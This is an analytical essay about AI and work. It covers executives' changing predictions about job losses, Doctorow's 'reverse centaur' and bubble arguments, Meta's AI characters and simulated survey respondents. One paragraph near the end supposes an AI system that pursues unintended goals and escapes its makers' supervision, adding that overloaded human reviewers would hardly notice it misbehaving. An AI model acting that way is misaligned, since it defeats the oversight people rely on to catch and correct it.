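In May and June 2026, several executives who had predicted mass replacement of workers began to sound much more like Huang. Dellinger collected examples in June. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta joined them that summer with a 6,500-word essay on the benefits of AI. *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI* (Wilkins, 2026) treats the essay as an attempt to win over the public.

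| Speaker | Earlier | Later | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | January 2024, Davos: AI models "are fundamentally labor-replacing tools". Early 2026, *Financial Times*: AI will fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months | June 2026, *The Verge*: "I said 'tasks'", which "does not mean jobs" | Dellinger |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | February 2024, Dubai: the industry should make technology "such that nobody has to program" | 2026, Patel's podcast: if we discourage people, "we're going to run out of software engineers" | Dellinger |
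| Sam Altman, OpenAI | June 2025, *Uncapped* podcast: "A lot of jobs will go away" | May 2026, Commonwealth Bank of Australia event: "delighted to be wrong" about entry-level office jobs | Rogelberg |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | May 2025, interview: AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs | May 2026, New York: after 90% automation, "everyone does the 10% of the job" | Axios, Lichtenberg |
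| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | January 2025, Joe Rogan's podcast: AI will soon work as "a sort of mid-level engineer" | Summer 2026, essay: it is "surprising" that AI developers' talk is "so filled with doom" | Axios, Wilkins |

Dellinger dates Huang's remark about programming to 2025, but Huang made it at the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2024. There he also disputed the common advice that every child should learn computer science, which is hard to reconcile with his later fear of a shortage. Dellinger quotes two other executives. In 2025 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wanted the industry to "really be straight up" about which groups AI might displace. By mid-2026 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, was describing agency, ambition and dignity as things "fulfilled through work and technology".

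Some of these reversals are smaller than they look. Suleyman did say "tasks" to the *Financial Times*, and at Davos in 2024 he expected AI to augment people for a couple of decades before the long-term question arose. Altman followed his 2025 prediction by saying that people are always good at finding new things to do. Almost immediately after invoking Jevons, Amodei added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause "this big disruption".

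Altman changed his mind most clearly. He told the Australian bank's chief executive on 26 May 2026 that he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then. *Tech Giant CEOs Retreat From AI Jobs Apocalypse Predictions Amid Revenue Push* quotes him as saying his economic intuitions had been "just off". He had also tried letting AI answer his email and Slack messages, but went back to answering them himself because he cared about dealing with people. Employment figures support him so far. Rogelberg cites the Yale Budget Lab, which found no significant change since late 2022 in the mix of occupations or in how long people from the jobs most exposed to AI stay unemployed.

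The less flattering explanation is that the old message had become bad for business. Wilkins describes growing public hostility to AI and its data centres, which has begun to worry political strategists and financiers. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to go public, each at a valuation of about $1 trillion, according to Rogelberg. Lichtenberg suggests Amodei may have had reasons to sound more cheerful while Anthropic was in a lawsuit with the Pentagon and facing difficult regulators.

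The share sales are weaker evidence than they seem. Investors who hope to capture some of the world's wages want to hear that AI will replace workers, so a reassuring message could lower the share price. Reassurance helps more with voters and regulators, who can block data centres, and with employees who have to agree to use the tools. Public anger therefore seems to me the better of the two cynical explanations.

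Neither fits Amodei well. In the week that Altman reassured the bankers, Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah said at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing human labour on a very large scale, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). In June Amodei again warned of lasting job losses and rejected the idea that AI needs "better marketing", though he, like Altman, had a share sale ahead of him. Warnings may help Anthropic's reputation as the careful company, but that would not explain his softer words in May. The simplest explanation for those is that he is unsure.

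Zuckerberg's optimism is the hardest to take at face value. Meta dismissed nearly 8,000 people in May, after projecting that it would spend at least $125 billion on AI infrastructure that year. Sophia Velastegui, formerly Microsoft's chief AI officer, told Axios that layoffs can help companies pay for AI, so the cuts do not prove that AI had taken over the work. But in that case, people lost their jobs to help fund the abundance that Zuckerberg's essay promised to share with everyone.

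Altman's statements so far don't show whether he changed his position because of new evidence or because it was convenient, but a change in the data might. McCrory has found that firms are hiring fewer young people for the jobs most exposed to AI. If that spreads to older workers, an executive who had changed his mind because of the figures should start warning again. Altman could do so without contradicting himself, since he told the bank that job losses remained a real risk.

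## Doctorow's account of replacement as a sales pitch

Cory Doctorow thinks executives who forecast that AI will replace workers are mainly talking to investors. He made this argument in a December 2025 lecture at the University of Washington, *The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Criticizing AI*, and expanded it in a book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, published in June 2026. He argues that AI companies can profit from promising to replace workers even if their products cannot do the work. He also accuses bosses of dreaming of a world without people, but that is a separate claim, since a company can promise to replace workers without wanting such a world.

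### Why dominant companies need a growth story

Doctorow's argument starts with a problem that companies such as Google have because they succeeded. Google handles about 90% of web searches, so it cannot grow much by winning more of them. This matters because investors pay for the profit they expect in later years as well as this year's. Doctorow measures this with the price-to-earnings ratio, a company's market value divided by its yearly profit. He gives Amazon's ratio as 36 and that of Target, an American retail chain, as 10.

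Suppose two companies each earn $1 billion a year. At Amazon's ratio the first is worth $36 billion, and at Target's the second is worth $10 billion. If investors decided the first company had stopped growing and valued it like the second, it would lose 72% of its value even if it kept all its customers.

Executives would feel that loss personally, because much of their pay comes in shares. Their company would also lose a convenient way to pay for things. Amazon can offer shares to a scarce engineer or to the owners of a start-up it wants to buy, while Target usually has to pay cash. Doctorow jokes that a company makes shares by typing zeroes into a spreadsheet. Each new share does dilute the existing ones, but shares buy more when their price is high.

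Doctorow's main example is Facebook, which lost about $240 billion of its value in one day in early 2022 after reporting disappointing growth. The example is less clear than he suggests, because the company also said that Apple's new privacy rules would cost it about $10 billion in sales that year. Kilian describes a second case in *Cory Doctorow Predicts the AI Bubble Will Burst*, a review of the book. Nvidia lost about $600 billion in a day in 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a much cheaper chatbot, though its shares later recovered.

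Doctorow thinks fear of such a fall has driven technology companies to chase one fashion after another, including online video, cryptocurrency and the metaverse. He thinks executives would like these bets to succeed, but care more about keeping investors convinced until the next fashion arrives.

Doctorow's account is plausible for Google and Meta. It fits OpenAI and Anthropic less well, because they have no saturated market to escape. It may still explain some of their funding, since Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have billions of dollars at stake in Anthropic, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* (2026). But the argument gives no way to distinguish a sales story from a sincere plan. If Google's executives truly expected AI to transform work, they would also spend heavily on it and tell their shareholders so.

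### The radiology example

Doctorow argues that AI makes a better growth story than the metaverse did because it offers investors a share of wages. In this story, an employer dismisses a worker, keeps half of the salary, and pays the other half to the AI company. Doctorow thinks this reasoning is behind Morgan Stanley's estimate of AI's value, and he illustrates it with a hospital.

Doctorow would welcome a hospital that bought AI as a second opinion. Its radiologists might read 98 X-rays a day instead of 100, because they would look again whenever the software disagreed with them, and they would find more tumours. But that makes radiology more expensive, and he does not believe anyone is investing hundreds of billions of dollars for that. He expects the salesman to tell the hospital to dismiss nine in ten of its radiologists and save $20 million a year. The hospital would pay the AI company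 $10 million and keep the other $10 million, and the remaining radiologists would sign off the machine's results.

In a June 2026 interview, Democracy Now!'s *How to Think About AI*, Doctorow uses a figure of $300,000 for the cost of a radiologist. He doesn't say how many radiologists this hospital employs, but at that cost it would have about 74 and keep seven or eight. If each of the 74 used to read 100 X-rays a day, each remaining radiologist would have to approve about 1,000. That allows about 29 seconds per X-ray in an eight-hour shift, down from nearly five minutes.

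He leaves out the cost of mistakes. Suppose each extra missed tumour costs the hospital $500,000 in treatment and compensation. Ten a year would halve its gain and twenty would cancel it. With 250 working days, this hospital reads about 1.85 million X-rays a year, so twenty extra misses would be roughly one in 90,000. Missed tumours can take years to be discovered, and the hospital might not notice such a small change until long after it had signed the contract. Meanwhile the AI company would have collected $10 million a year, and its early investors could have sold their shares at a profit. The company and these investors need others to believe the story, but they can profit even if it turns out to be false.

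Doctorow concedes that radiologists may avoid this. He told Democracy Now! that they are in short supply and can largely dictate how hospitals use the tools. AI can also save labour without making care worse. In a large Swedish trial of breast screening, AI support cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, and they found more cancers.

The half-and-half split is a guess too. Even if the AI company's software read every X-ray perfectly, a rival might offer equally good software for $2 million. The hospital would then keep $18 million and the radiologists would still be out of work, but the first company would lose most of the income its investors expected.

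Doctorow also argues that AI investment can pay off only by replacing well-paid workers. Evidence from 2026 weakens this claim. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by July, and sees no large effect on employment so far. That revenue is less than 0.2% of the $60 trillion that Mechanize's founders estimate the world pays in wages, so employers could recover it by making their staff very slightly more productive. But the companies plan to spend much more than that, and selling tools for existing workers may not bring in enough to cover it.

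### Reverse centaurs and people who take the blame

Doctorow uses "centaur" to mean a person assisted by a machine, such as a cyclist or a writer with a spellchecker. A reverse centaur is a person who assists a machine and has to keep up with it. He describes an Amazon delivery driver whose eyes and mouth are monitored by cameras and who loses points for looking the wrong way. Amazon needs the driver because the van cannot drive itself or carry a parcel to the door.

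The same software can have either effect, depending on who decides how to use it. Doctorow says workers tend to use the time they save to do the job better, while an owner who has bought an expensive machine wants as much output as possible before it wears out. Solove (2026), in *Cory Doctorow's The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, quotes a passage in which Doctorow uses this difference to explain why some people call an AI tool worse than useless and others say it has improved their lives. He says the first group had the tool imposed on them, and the second chose when to use it.

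The radiologists who stay at the hospital are a particular kind of reverse centaur, because they sign the diagnosis and take the blame if it is wrong. Doctorow calls each of them an "accountability sink", a term he borrows from the writer Dan Davies. *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox* (Doctorow, 2025) explains the idea with a real case from the same year, in which the media company Hearst published a summer reading guide that recommended books a chatbot had invented. The freelance writer who had compiled the guide publicly took the blame.

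A hospital usually has to pay for its employees' negligence, so blaming a radiologist does not remove the cost. Blaming the radiologist may still protect the manager who bought the software and the company that sold it.

Careful staff would still miss errors, because people find it hard to stay alert for things that rarely happen. Doctorow calls this automation blindness. Airport screeners are good at spotting water bottles, which they see all day, but often miss the weapons that government testers try to smuggle past them. Experiments support him. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for particular objects. The searchers missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

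Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experienced radiologists. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists judged about 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. Having a radiologist check an AI's suggestions may therefore protect patients much less than they assume.

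Programmers face a similar problem but have better defences. Much software relies on libraries, ready-made code that programmers download by name. If most libraries follow one naming pattern, an AI may invent a name that fits the pattern but belongs to no library. An attacker who guesses that name can publish a malicious library under it, and the AI's program will download it. Doctorow imagines an exhausted reviewer who has to notice this. A company could instead have a computer reject every library that is not on an approved list. No such check exists for X-rays, because nobody knows for certain whether a shadow was a tumour until later. Reverse centaurs are likely to fare worst in jobs like reading X-rays, where only a person can catch the error and nobody learns the right answer until it is too late.

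### Programmers as an advertisement

Doctorow thinks AI companies have two reasons to dismiss programmers, to save their wages and to advertise AI. "Firing coders is an ad for AI," he says in the lecture. Programmers have been among the best-paid and most sought-after workers in the economy, so a company that seems able to replace them seems able to replace anyone.

He makes a similar claim about AI-generated pictures. Illustrators earn so little that replacing all of them would not cover the cost of the image generators, so he concludes that the pictures exist to impress the public. A simpler explanation is that the internet supplied plenty of pictures to train on and people enjoy making new ones. But he is right that investors cannot be after the illustrators' wages.

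For programmers, the claim is hard to test, because dismissals meant to impress customers would look the same as dismissals meant to save money or pay for data centres. Cuts meant to advertise AI would at least need to be publicly linked to it. When Amazon cut about 14,000 office jobs in October 2025, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said AI was not the reason, which would be odd if the cuts were meant to sell AI.

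Doctorow adds that bosses most want to replace senior programmers, who cost the most and are the most likely to catch an AI's mistakes. But the hiring slowdown that Anthropic's McCrory found affects young people. Companies may be keeping experienced staff because they need someone to check the AI's work.

### Is AI a bubble?

In a bubble, people pay more for an asset than its future income can justify, usually because they hope to sell it for even more. Doctorow was already calling AI a bubble in December 2023, in *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*. In *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh*, from September 2025, he recounted a student asking him whether a third of the stock market was in seven AI companies that could never become profitable. He said yes. In June 2026 he told Democracy Now! that the industry had spent $1.4 trillion and was earning at most $50 billion a year, and that every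 new customer added to its losses.

Revenue has since grown much faster than his argument would imply. Todd notes that superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The two companies passed that figure by July. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the total at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Two companies were thus earning at twice the rate Doctorow had given for the whole industry two months before. He had also compared several years of spending with one year of revenue, which exaggerates the gap because a data centre earns money for years after a company has paid for it.

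Todd's assessment is useful here because he also checked his own forecasts, and he thinks his prediction of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may be too high.

Anthropic's costs give Doctorow more support. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a net loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter, based on accounts the company published in the autumn before selling shares to the public. Over nine months it lost $104 billion, but $94 billion of that was an accounting charge connected with its financing, which leaves about $10 billion. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) says the company also "swung back" to an operating loss, a measure that ignores most financing effects, so it had made an operating profit earlier. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026)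 attributes the change to its computing bill. A company that lost money on every customer could not reach an operating profit by adding customers, so Doctorow's claim about losses is too strong. But the return to a loss shows that computing costs can grow faster than revenue, even when revenue is growing very fast.

Anthropic has also promised to spend far more. By November it had agreed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That averages about $108 billion a year, a third more than its run rate at the end of October. If its revenue grew by half and then stopped growing, it could pay for the computing but little else. It has warned investors that growth may slow sharply, Ehsan reports. Doctorow's picture of a company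 that must keep growing fits Anthropic, but the pressure comes from its contracts, not from a saturated market.

Investors became nervous in the autumn. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, a share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% in a day, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. An index of chipmakers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. Reuters attributed the November fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and the chance that the Democrats' midterm victory might slow the building of data centres. Before Anthropic's share sale, The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) cited reports that the company hoped for a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. On 26 November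 Michael Parekh's newsletter put its market value at about $1.2 trillion.

These falls don't show that AI companies have no route to profit. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value after the dot-com boom, while people kept buying more online every year. Rising revenue doesn't rule out a bubble, because share prices can rise even faster. On the present evidence, AI shares may well have been too expensive, but Doctorow's claim that the companies can never make money looks much weaker than it did when he first made it.

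Doctorow predicts that when the money runs out, companies will switch off the chatbots that replaced people. By then those people will have retrained or retired, and nobody will be left to do the work, so he calls AI the asbestos in the walls of our society. A fall in share prices alone would not shut the chatbots down. If an AI company went bankrupt, a buyer could take over its models and run them without repaying the original investors. Doctorow expects cheap chips and free, open-source models to outlast the crash, much as the fibre-optic cables of the telecoms company WorldCom outlasted its fraud. A crash could therefore make it cheaper to replace a call-centre worker with AI.

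### If the systems work

In *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, the security specialist Daniel Miessler (2025) admires the idea of the reverse centaur but objects that it describes a passing stage. In his account, delivery drivers first drive the van themselves, then assist a van that mostly drives itself, and finally a robot makes the delivery alone. Miessler expects most jobs to disappear permanently and thinks Doctorow harms people by encouraging them to wait for AI to go away. He also sees no point in blaming companies, which in his view hire people only when they have no choice.

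Miessler offers little evidence that the job losses will be permanent, and employment figures do not yet support him. But he is right that Doctorow underrates the technology. Doctorow calls AI a word-guessing program, and in October 2026 he was still telling Jacobin that language models sometimes put a chess piece on an occupied square because they do not know what a chessboard is. By then, Todd notes, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. It also seemed to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, though formal validation could take several years. AI's score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, had risen from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026. Success in mathematics does not show that AI can do radiology, but Doctorow's description of how the programs work did not predict these results, so it is a poor guide to what they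 will fail at next.

His treatment of catastrophic risk has the same weakness. He says AI bosses love people who fear that AI will end the world, because a machine that powerful must also be worth a lot of money. Forbidding companies to destroy humanity would not cost them a dollar of investment either. He says expecting a bigger language model to become conscious is like breeding ever faster horses and expecting one to give birth to a locomotive.

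People who worry about AI safety can reply that a frightening claim may suit a company and still be true. Drug companies profit from fear of diseases that are real. Like a virus, an AI system could be dangerous without being conscious. It would only need to be capable, pursue something its makers did not intend and escape their supervision. Rules to prevent that would cost companies money, for example by delaying a product until it passed its tests. Doctorow's best idea even supports the worry he dismisses, because a person who approves 1,000 results a day would struggle to notice a machine misbehaving.

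Doctorow tells critics to ask whom a machine works for, and the introduction to Jacobin's *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* (2026) calls the question of whether AI can do your job a "blind alley". But several of his own conclusions depend on whether AI can do the job.

| Doctorow's conclusion | If AI does the job badly | If AI does the job well |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant companies gain by promising to replace workers | True | True |
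| Employers and AI companies take the workers' wages | True until employers have to hire again | True, and for longer |
| The remaining staff take the blame for errors | True | True while a person must sign, but there are fewer errors |
| Customers should side with the workers | True, because they get worse service | Doubtful for customers who gain from a cheaper service |
| After a crash, nobody can do the work | Possible | Unlikely, because someone will keep the systems running |

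Doctorow says in the lecture that if AI could do your job, "this would still be a problem", because society would have to decide what to do with everyone AI had put out of work. But he immediately goes on to argue that AI can't do your job. He also admits that someone afraid of cancer might accept the loss of America's 32,000 radiologists, with retraining or a basic income for them, if everyone could then have a scan. His plan for resisting AI relies on an alliance between workers and the people they serve, and good AI would weaken that alliance.

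One of Doctorow's remedies, denying copyright to work made by AI, would help some workers whether or not AI can do their jobs. The US Copyright Office holds that only human creations can have copyright, so anyone may copy and sell a film or picture that a machine made by itself. A studio that wants to own its films therefore has to pay people to create them. This helps writers and illustrators, but it would do nothing for radiologists, because a hospital does not need copyright in its diagnoses.

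## The picture of products without employees or customers

Doctorow also charges that bosses dream of a world without people, where products appear on request and everyone else is a statistic. Part of this charge is easy to check, because some companies do offer products that stand in for writers, friends or customers. But when he calls billionaires solipsists, people who think that only their own mind is real, he can only infer their private beliefs from what they say and do.

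### Billionaires and game characters

Doctorow (2025), in *Zuckermuskian solopsism*, starts from Elon Musk's habit of calling people he disagrees with NPCs, or non-player characters, the figures in a video game that software controls. Doctorow suggests that running a large online service encourages this view, because the owner mostly sees users as totals on a screen. If the owner moves a "buy" button and sales rise, he sees the increase but not the customer who regretted the purchase or the one who could no longer find the button. Doctorow also thinks that nobody becomes a billionaire without hurting many people, and that this is easier to do if they don't seem real.

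Two of Doctorow's quotations are weaker evidence than they look. Musk did tell the podcaster Joe Rogan that empathy was the fundamental weakness of Western civilisation, but he also said empathy was good and people should think it through. Doctorow says Sam Altman claims that humanity is nothing more than a "stochastic parrot", a critics' term for a program that strings likely words together without understanding them. Altman posted the remark as a joke days after ChatGPT came out, and he called himself a parrot too, which a solipsist would not have done.

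A reader replied to Doctorow that Musk and Zuckerberg may simply have power over more people than anyone can care about, and that the same could happen to any of us. This seems more likely than solipsism. Public health officials also work with totals, and they don't doubt that individual patients exist. Looking at a screen all day might lead someone to overlook individuals, but it is a weaker explanation for doubting that they exist.

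A year later Doctorow reversed part of his explanation. In *Eternal Sloptember*, an August 2026 post on his blog Pluralistic, he argues that Zuckerberg founded Facebook because he already saw people as abstractions, rather than learning to see them that way by running it. He points out that the young Zuckerberg privately mocked users for trusting him with their data. Zuckerberg has since collected information about billions of people while buying the houses around his own home to keep neighbours at a distance. But this behaviour could also be ordinary selfishness, since he may know that other people value their privacy and disregard it anyway.

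### The toy steering wheel

Doctorow has a separate explanation for why bosses believe AI salesmen. In *A post-American, enshittification-resistant internet*, a speech to a hackers' congress in Hamburg on 28 December 2025, he says bosses secretly understand that the firm would run well if they stayed at home but would stop if the workers did. He says they fear that they are sitting in the back seat with a toy steering wheel, and that the promise of AI is that it will connect the wheel to the car. The blogger Bez Lightyear reproduces the passage in *AI and Bosses*.

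The comparison would explain why a boss might accept a chatbot that works badly, since the boss is paying partly to feel in charge. But it compares one absent boss with an entire absent workforce, and most firms would also survive a week without any one of their accountants. Bosses also seem to matter more than the joke implies. Morten Bennedsen and colleagues found that Danish companies became less profitable when their chief executives went into hospital, and that the illness of other senior managers had no similar effect. Doctorow could reply that he is describing what bosses fear, and that the fear may be mistaken.

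AI also wouldn't give bosses as much control as the image suggests. If the owner of the call centre replaced all 100 workers with one company's AI agent, the owner would depend on a single supplier who could raise the price, instead of on workers who could each resign.

A reader of Pluralistic's *A world without people* (2026) offered a less psychological explanation. Much of an executive's work is guessing about strategy, which a chatbot can imitate fairly well. Executives who notice this may assume that the jobs below theirs are even easier to automate. On this account, they misjudge their employees' work, as Masnick and Levie also think, but do not want to be rid of the employees.

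### Films without writers

In his December 2025 lecture, Doctorow gave his clearest illustration by imagining a film studio executive who asks for *E.T.* again, but about a dog, with a love interest and a car chase. Writers would laugh at the executive, but a chatbot would produce the script. Doctorow similarly thinks that the bosses of news companies dislike news and give the writing to AI as another way of devaluing it.

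Hollywood's writers asked for limits on AI in 2023, but the studios at first refused and offered annual meetings about technology instead. After a 148-day strike, the writers won a contract that forbids studios from making them use AI but lets them choose to use it if the studio agrees. McGuirk (2026), in *Cory Doctorow*, reports Doctorow's view that collective bargaining is the only thing that has ever stopped AI in the creative industries.

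The studios' first answer shows that they wanted to stay free to use AI, but it doesn't show why. Saving money is a weaker motive for a studio than for a call centre. If a script costs $2 million and the film costs $100 million, a free script would cut the budget by 2%, and a bad script could lose far more than that. Studios might therefore also want to avoid arguments with writers, as Doctorow says. But they could also want scripts faster, or want leverage in pay negotiations.

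### Science without scientists and government without civil servants

Some of Doctorow's examples are about politicians. The Jackpot's *A World Without People* excerpts his January 2026 post about President Donald Trump. Doctorow says the Trump administration fired or forced out a critical mass of government scientists while promising that AI would produce a great breakthrough every year. He concludes that Trump cares more about the fantasy of science without scientists than about whether any science happens.

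Slashdot's *US Government Lost More Than 10,000 STEM PhDs Last Year* summarises a report in the journal *Science* on the loss of federal staff with doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2025. At most agencies the most common reasons were retirement and quitting, though fear of dismissal and buyout offers probably influenced many of these departures. About 4,000 people, more than a fifth of the staff, left NASA in six months, according to The Planetary Society's *4,000 gone*. The society blames orders to prepare for severe budget cuts.

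Neither account says that the government expected AI to do the missing scientists' work. Trump's main AI programme for science, the Genesis Mission, also relies on the Energy Department's national laboratories, which employ thousands of researchers. The evidence shows that the administration cut science and promoted AI at the same time, but the link between the two is Doctorow's interpretation.

Doctorow also argues that AI can't do science. He cites Google DeepMind's 2023 announcement that its software had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, which it compared to 800 years of knowledge, and calls these discoveries useless. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, the materials scientists he cites, looked at a sample and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. But DeepMind also reported that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures, so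 the software had predicted some real materials. The list is best understood as suggestions that chemists still have to test. AI's more recent successes in mathematics also make Doctorow's general claim look out of date.

The evidence that anyone aims to run a government without civil servants is thinner. In February 2025 an unnamed US official told the *Washington Post* that the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team that Musk then led, ultimately aimed to replace human staff with machines. The official was observing the team's work, not speaking for the team. Still, a government could act on Doctorow's fantasy for longer than most companies, because people who get a wrong answer from the benefits office can't go to a competitor, as a shop's customers can.

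### Ageing countries without migrants

In a column for The Nerve, a British news site, Doctorow extends the charge to politicians who oppose immigration. A rich country with an ageing population needs more people of working age, and encouraging couples to have more children would not help for about two decades. Politicians whose keenest supporters dislike migrants must therefore choose between losing votes and running short of workers. AI seems to offer them a way out, since a machine can do a migrant's job without bringing a language or culture, or asking for anything.

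Several powerful people have openly said much the same thing. At Davos in January 2026, Alex Karp, head of the data company Palantir, said AI made it hard to see why a country would need large-scale immigration, except for people with very specialised skills. Brooke Rollins, the US agriculture secretary, said in July 2025 that deportations would continue while farming moved towards automation and an entirely American workforce. These statements make the migrant comparison better documented than most of Doctorow's examples. But Karp also expected plenty of jobs for a country's own citizens, so he was wishing for fewer foreigners rather than a world without people.

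Doctorow overstates the economics when he says immigration is the only way for such a country to stay wealthy. Suppose a country has 10 million workers and loses 1 million of them over ten years because more people retire than leave school. To produce as much as before, each remaining worker must produce about 11% more by the end of the decade, or roughly 1% more each year. Many rich countries have managed that without AI. The harder problem is that shortages would be concentrated in jobs such as nursing and fruit picking, where machines have made slower progress.

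Ageing also gives countries a reason to automate that is unrelated to dislike of migrants. Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo have found that countries whose populations age faster adopt more industrial robots. A government may want both machines and migrants to fill vacancies. Japan, which has one of the world's oldest populations, is a leading maker of robots and had a record 2.3 million foreign workers in October 2024.

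### Meta's AI friends

Doctorow's most developed example is Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In Pluralistic's *Social media without socializing* (2026), he argues that users' friends are a problem for Zuckerberg. Meta earns more when people spend longer looking at advertisements, but friends often exchange a few words and then get on with their day. So Meta began showing users more posts by creators, who earn money when strangers watch them. He adds that creators complain about how Meta treats them, while chatbots could keep users scrolling without making demands on Meta.

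In an April 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Zuckerberg made his best-known remark on the subject, that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants "something like 15" (FlowingData, 2025). The numbers are doubtful. The closest source that 404 Media, a technology news site, could find was a therapy company's 2024 survey of men, who reported three close friends on average. Pixel Envy's *Meta's A.I. Television* suggests that the figure of three matches a 2021 survey by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. An Atlantic article on Magzter notes that most American adults say they have at least three close friends, but agrees with Zuckerberg that Americans have become much less sociable.

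Doctorow says Zuckerberg announced that he would solve this shortage with chatbots. Zuckerberg was more careful, saying that AI would "probably not" replace in-person friendships and that physical connections were better in many ways. An executive in his position would probably say this whatever Meta's plans were, so its products are better evidence of them.

Such products have existed for longer than Doctorow's latest post suggests. Meta launched AI characters with Instagram and Facebook profiles in 2023. Users almost universally ignored the characters, which stopped posting in early 2024, according to 404 Media's *Meta's AI profiles are indistinguishable from terrible spam that took over Facebook*. Willison quotes its reporter, who wrote that people had "wholly rejected them".

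In December 2024 Connor Hayes, who ran Meta's generative AI products, told the *Financial Times* that he expected AI characters to exist on its platforms "kind of in the same way that accounts do", with their own pictures and posts. Nover's *Meta wants AI users but maybe not like this* describes this as part of an effort to make the platforms more entertaining and engaging. Angry users soon found the old profiles and assumed they were the first of many. In January 2025 Meta said that Hayes had been describing a vision, not a new product. It deleted the remaining profiles, saying that a fault prevented people from blocking them. It also said that humans had been managing the profiles.

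In August 2026 Doctorow wrote that Zuckerberg had "now" announced a plan to flood Facebook and Instagram with AI material. He linked to MediaPost's *Meta Adding Millions Of AI-Generated 'Users' To IG, Facebook*, which only relays the Hayes interview, by then 19 months old. BGR's *AI-generated accounts are coming to Facebook and Instagram* covered the same story in December 2024. The link therefore doesn't show that Zuckerberg made a new decision in 2026 to replace people's friends.

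Doctorow also says that Meta had to kill off its last batch of chatbots because they drew children into sexual role-play. Reuters did report in August 2025 that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and Meta removed those passages. In January 2026 Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version, but it did not abandon the product, and adults could still use it. Two months later it agreed to buy Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and humans only watch. Moltbook comes close to being social media without people, though Meta may have wanted its founders more than its audience.

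Doctorow thinks Meta's plan would defeat itself. People stay on Facebook because their friends are there and they can't all agree on where else to go. If chatbots replaced those friends, users would have less reason to stay. He concludes that only someone who doubts other people are real could expect them to prefer chatbots.

Zuckerberg had a more ordinary reason to expect it. In a November 2025 ruling in Meta's favour, a US judge noted that people spent only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, looking at friends' posts. If strangers' videos already hold most of users' attention, an executive might reasonably think that machine-made videos could too. This could still be a mistake, because someone may open Instagram to answer a friend and then watch strangers for half an hour. In that case, the friend matters far more than the share of time spent on friends' posts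 would indicate.

Meta's conduct is the best available evidence of whether Zuckerberg puts the fantasy before money. Meta stopped posting in its characters' names and then deleted them, whereas a company with no interest in what people wanted would have kept posting. It has kept trying new versions, as companies often do with a product they hope will eventually make money.

### Simulated customers

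Firms have also started to ask simulated customers for their opinions. A toothpaste maker can describe an imaginary person to a language model, such as a 45-year-old nurse with two children, and ask how likely the nurse is to buy a new product. The company can repeat this with thousands of imaginary people in an afternoon, for much less than a survey costs.

When researchers ask a model to answer a survey with a rating from one to five, it tends to choose the middle. In 2025 Benjamin Maier and colleagues, some of them at the toothpaste maker Colgate-Palmolive, asked models to answer in words, then used software to compare each answer with sample sentences for each rating. They checked the results against 57 surveys of personal care products, with 9,300 human responses. The simulated answers achieved 90% of the reliability that the researchers would expect from repeating the surveys with real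 people.

Simulating particular individuals is much harder. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of real Americans from detailed information each person had already given. They ran 19 studies on both the people and their twins and compared 164 outcomes. The correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was only about 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The twins' answers varied less than the people's. The twins worked better for educated, well-paid and politically moderate people, so a firm relying on them would be most likely to misjudge its poorer customers.

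These findings are compatible because a forecast can be right on average and wrong about most individuals. A company choosing between two flavours of toothpaste may need only the average. It has less reason to trust a simulation when a product is unlike anything in the model's training data. Jessica Hullman and colleagues argue in *This Human Study Did Not Involve Human Subjects* (2026) that simulations can help researchers explore ideas, but that firm conclusions need answers from real people to correct for the models' errors. A company that followed this advice would still have to talk to customers, though to fewer of them.

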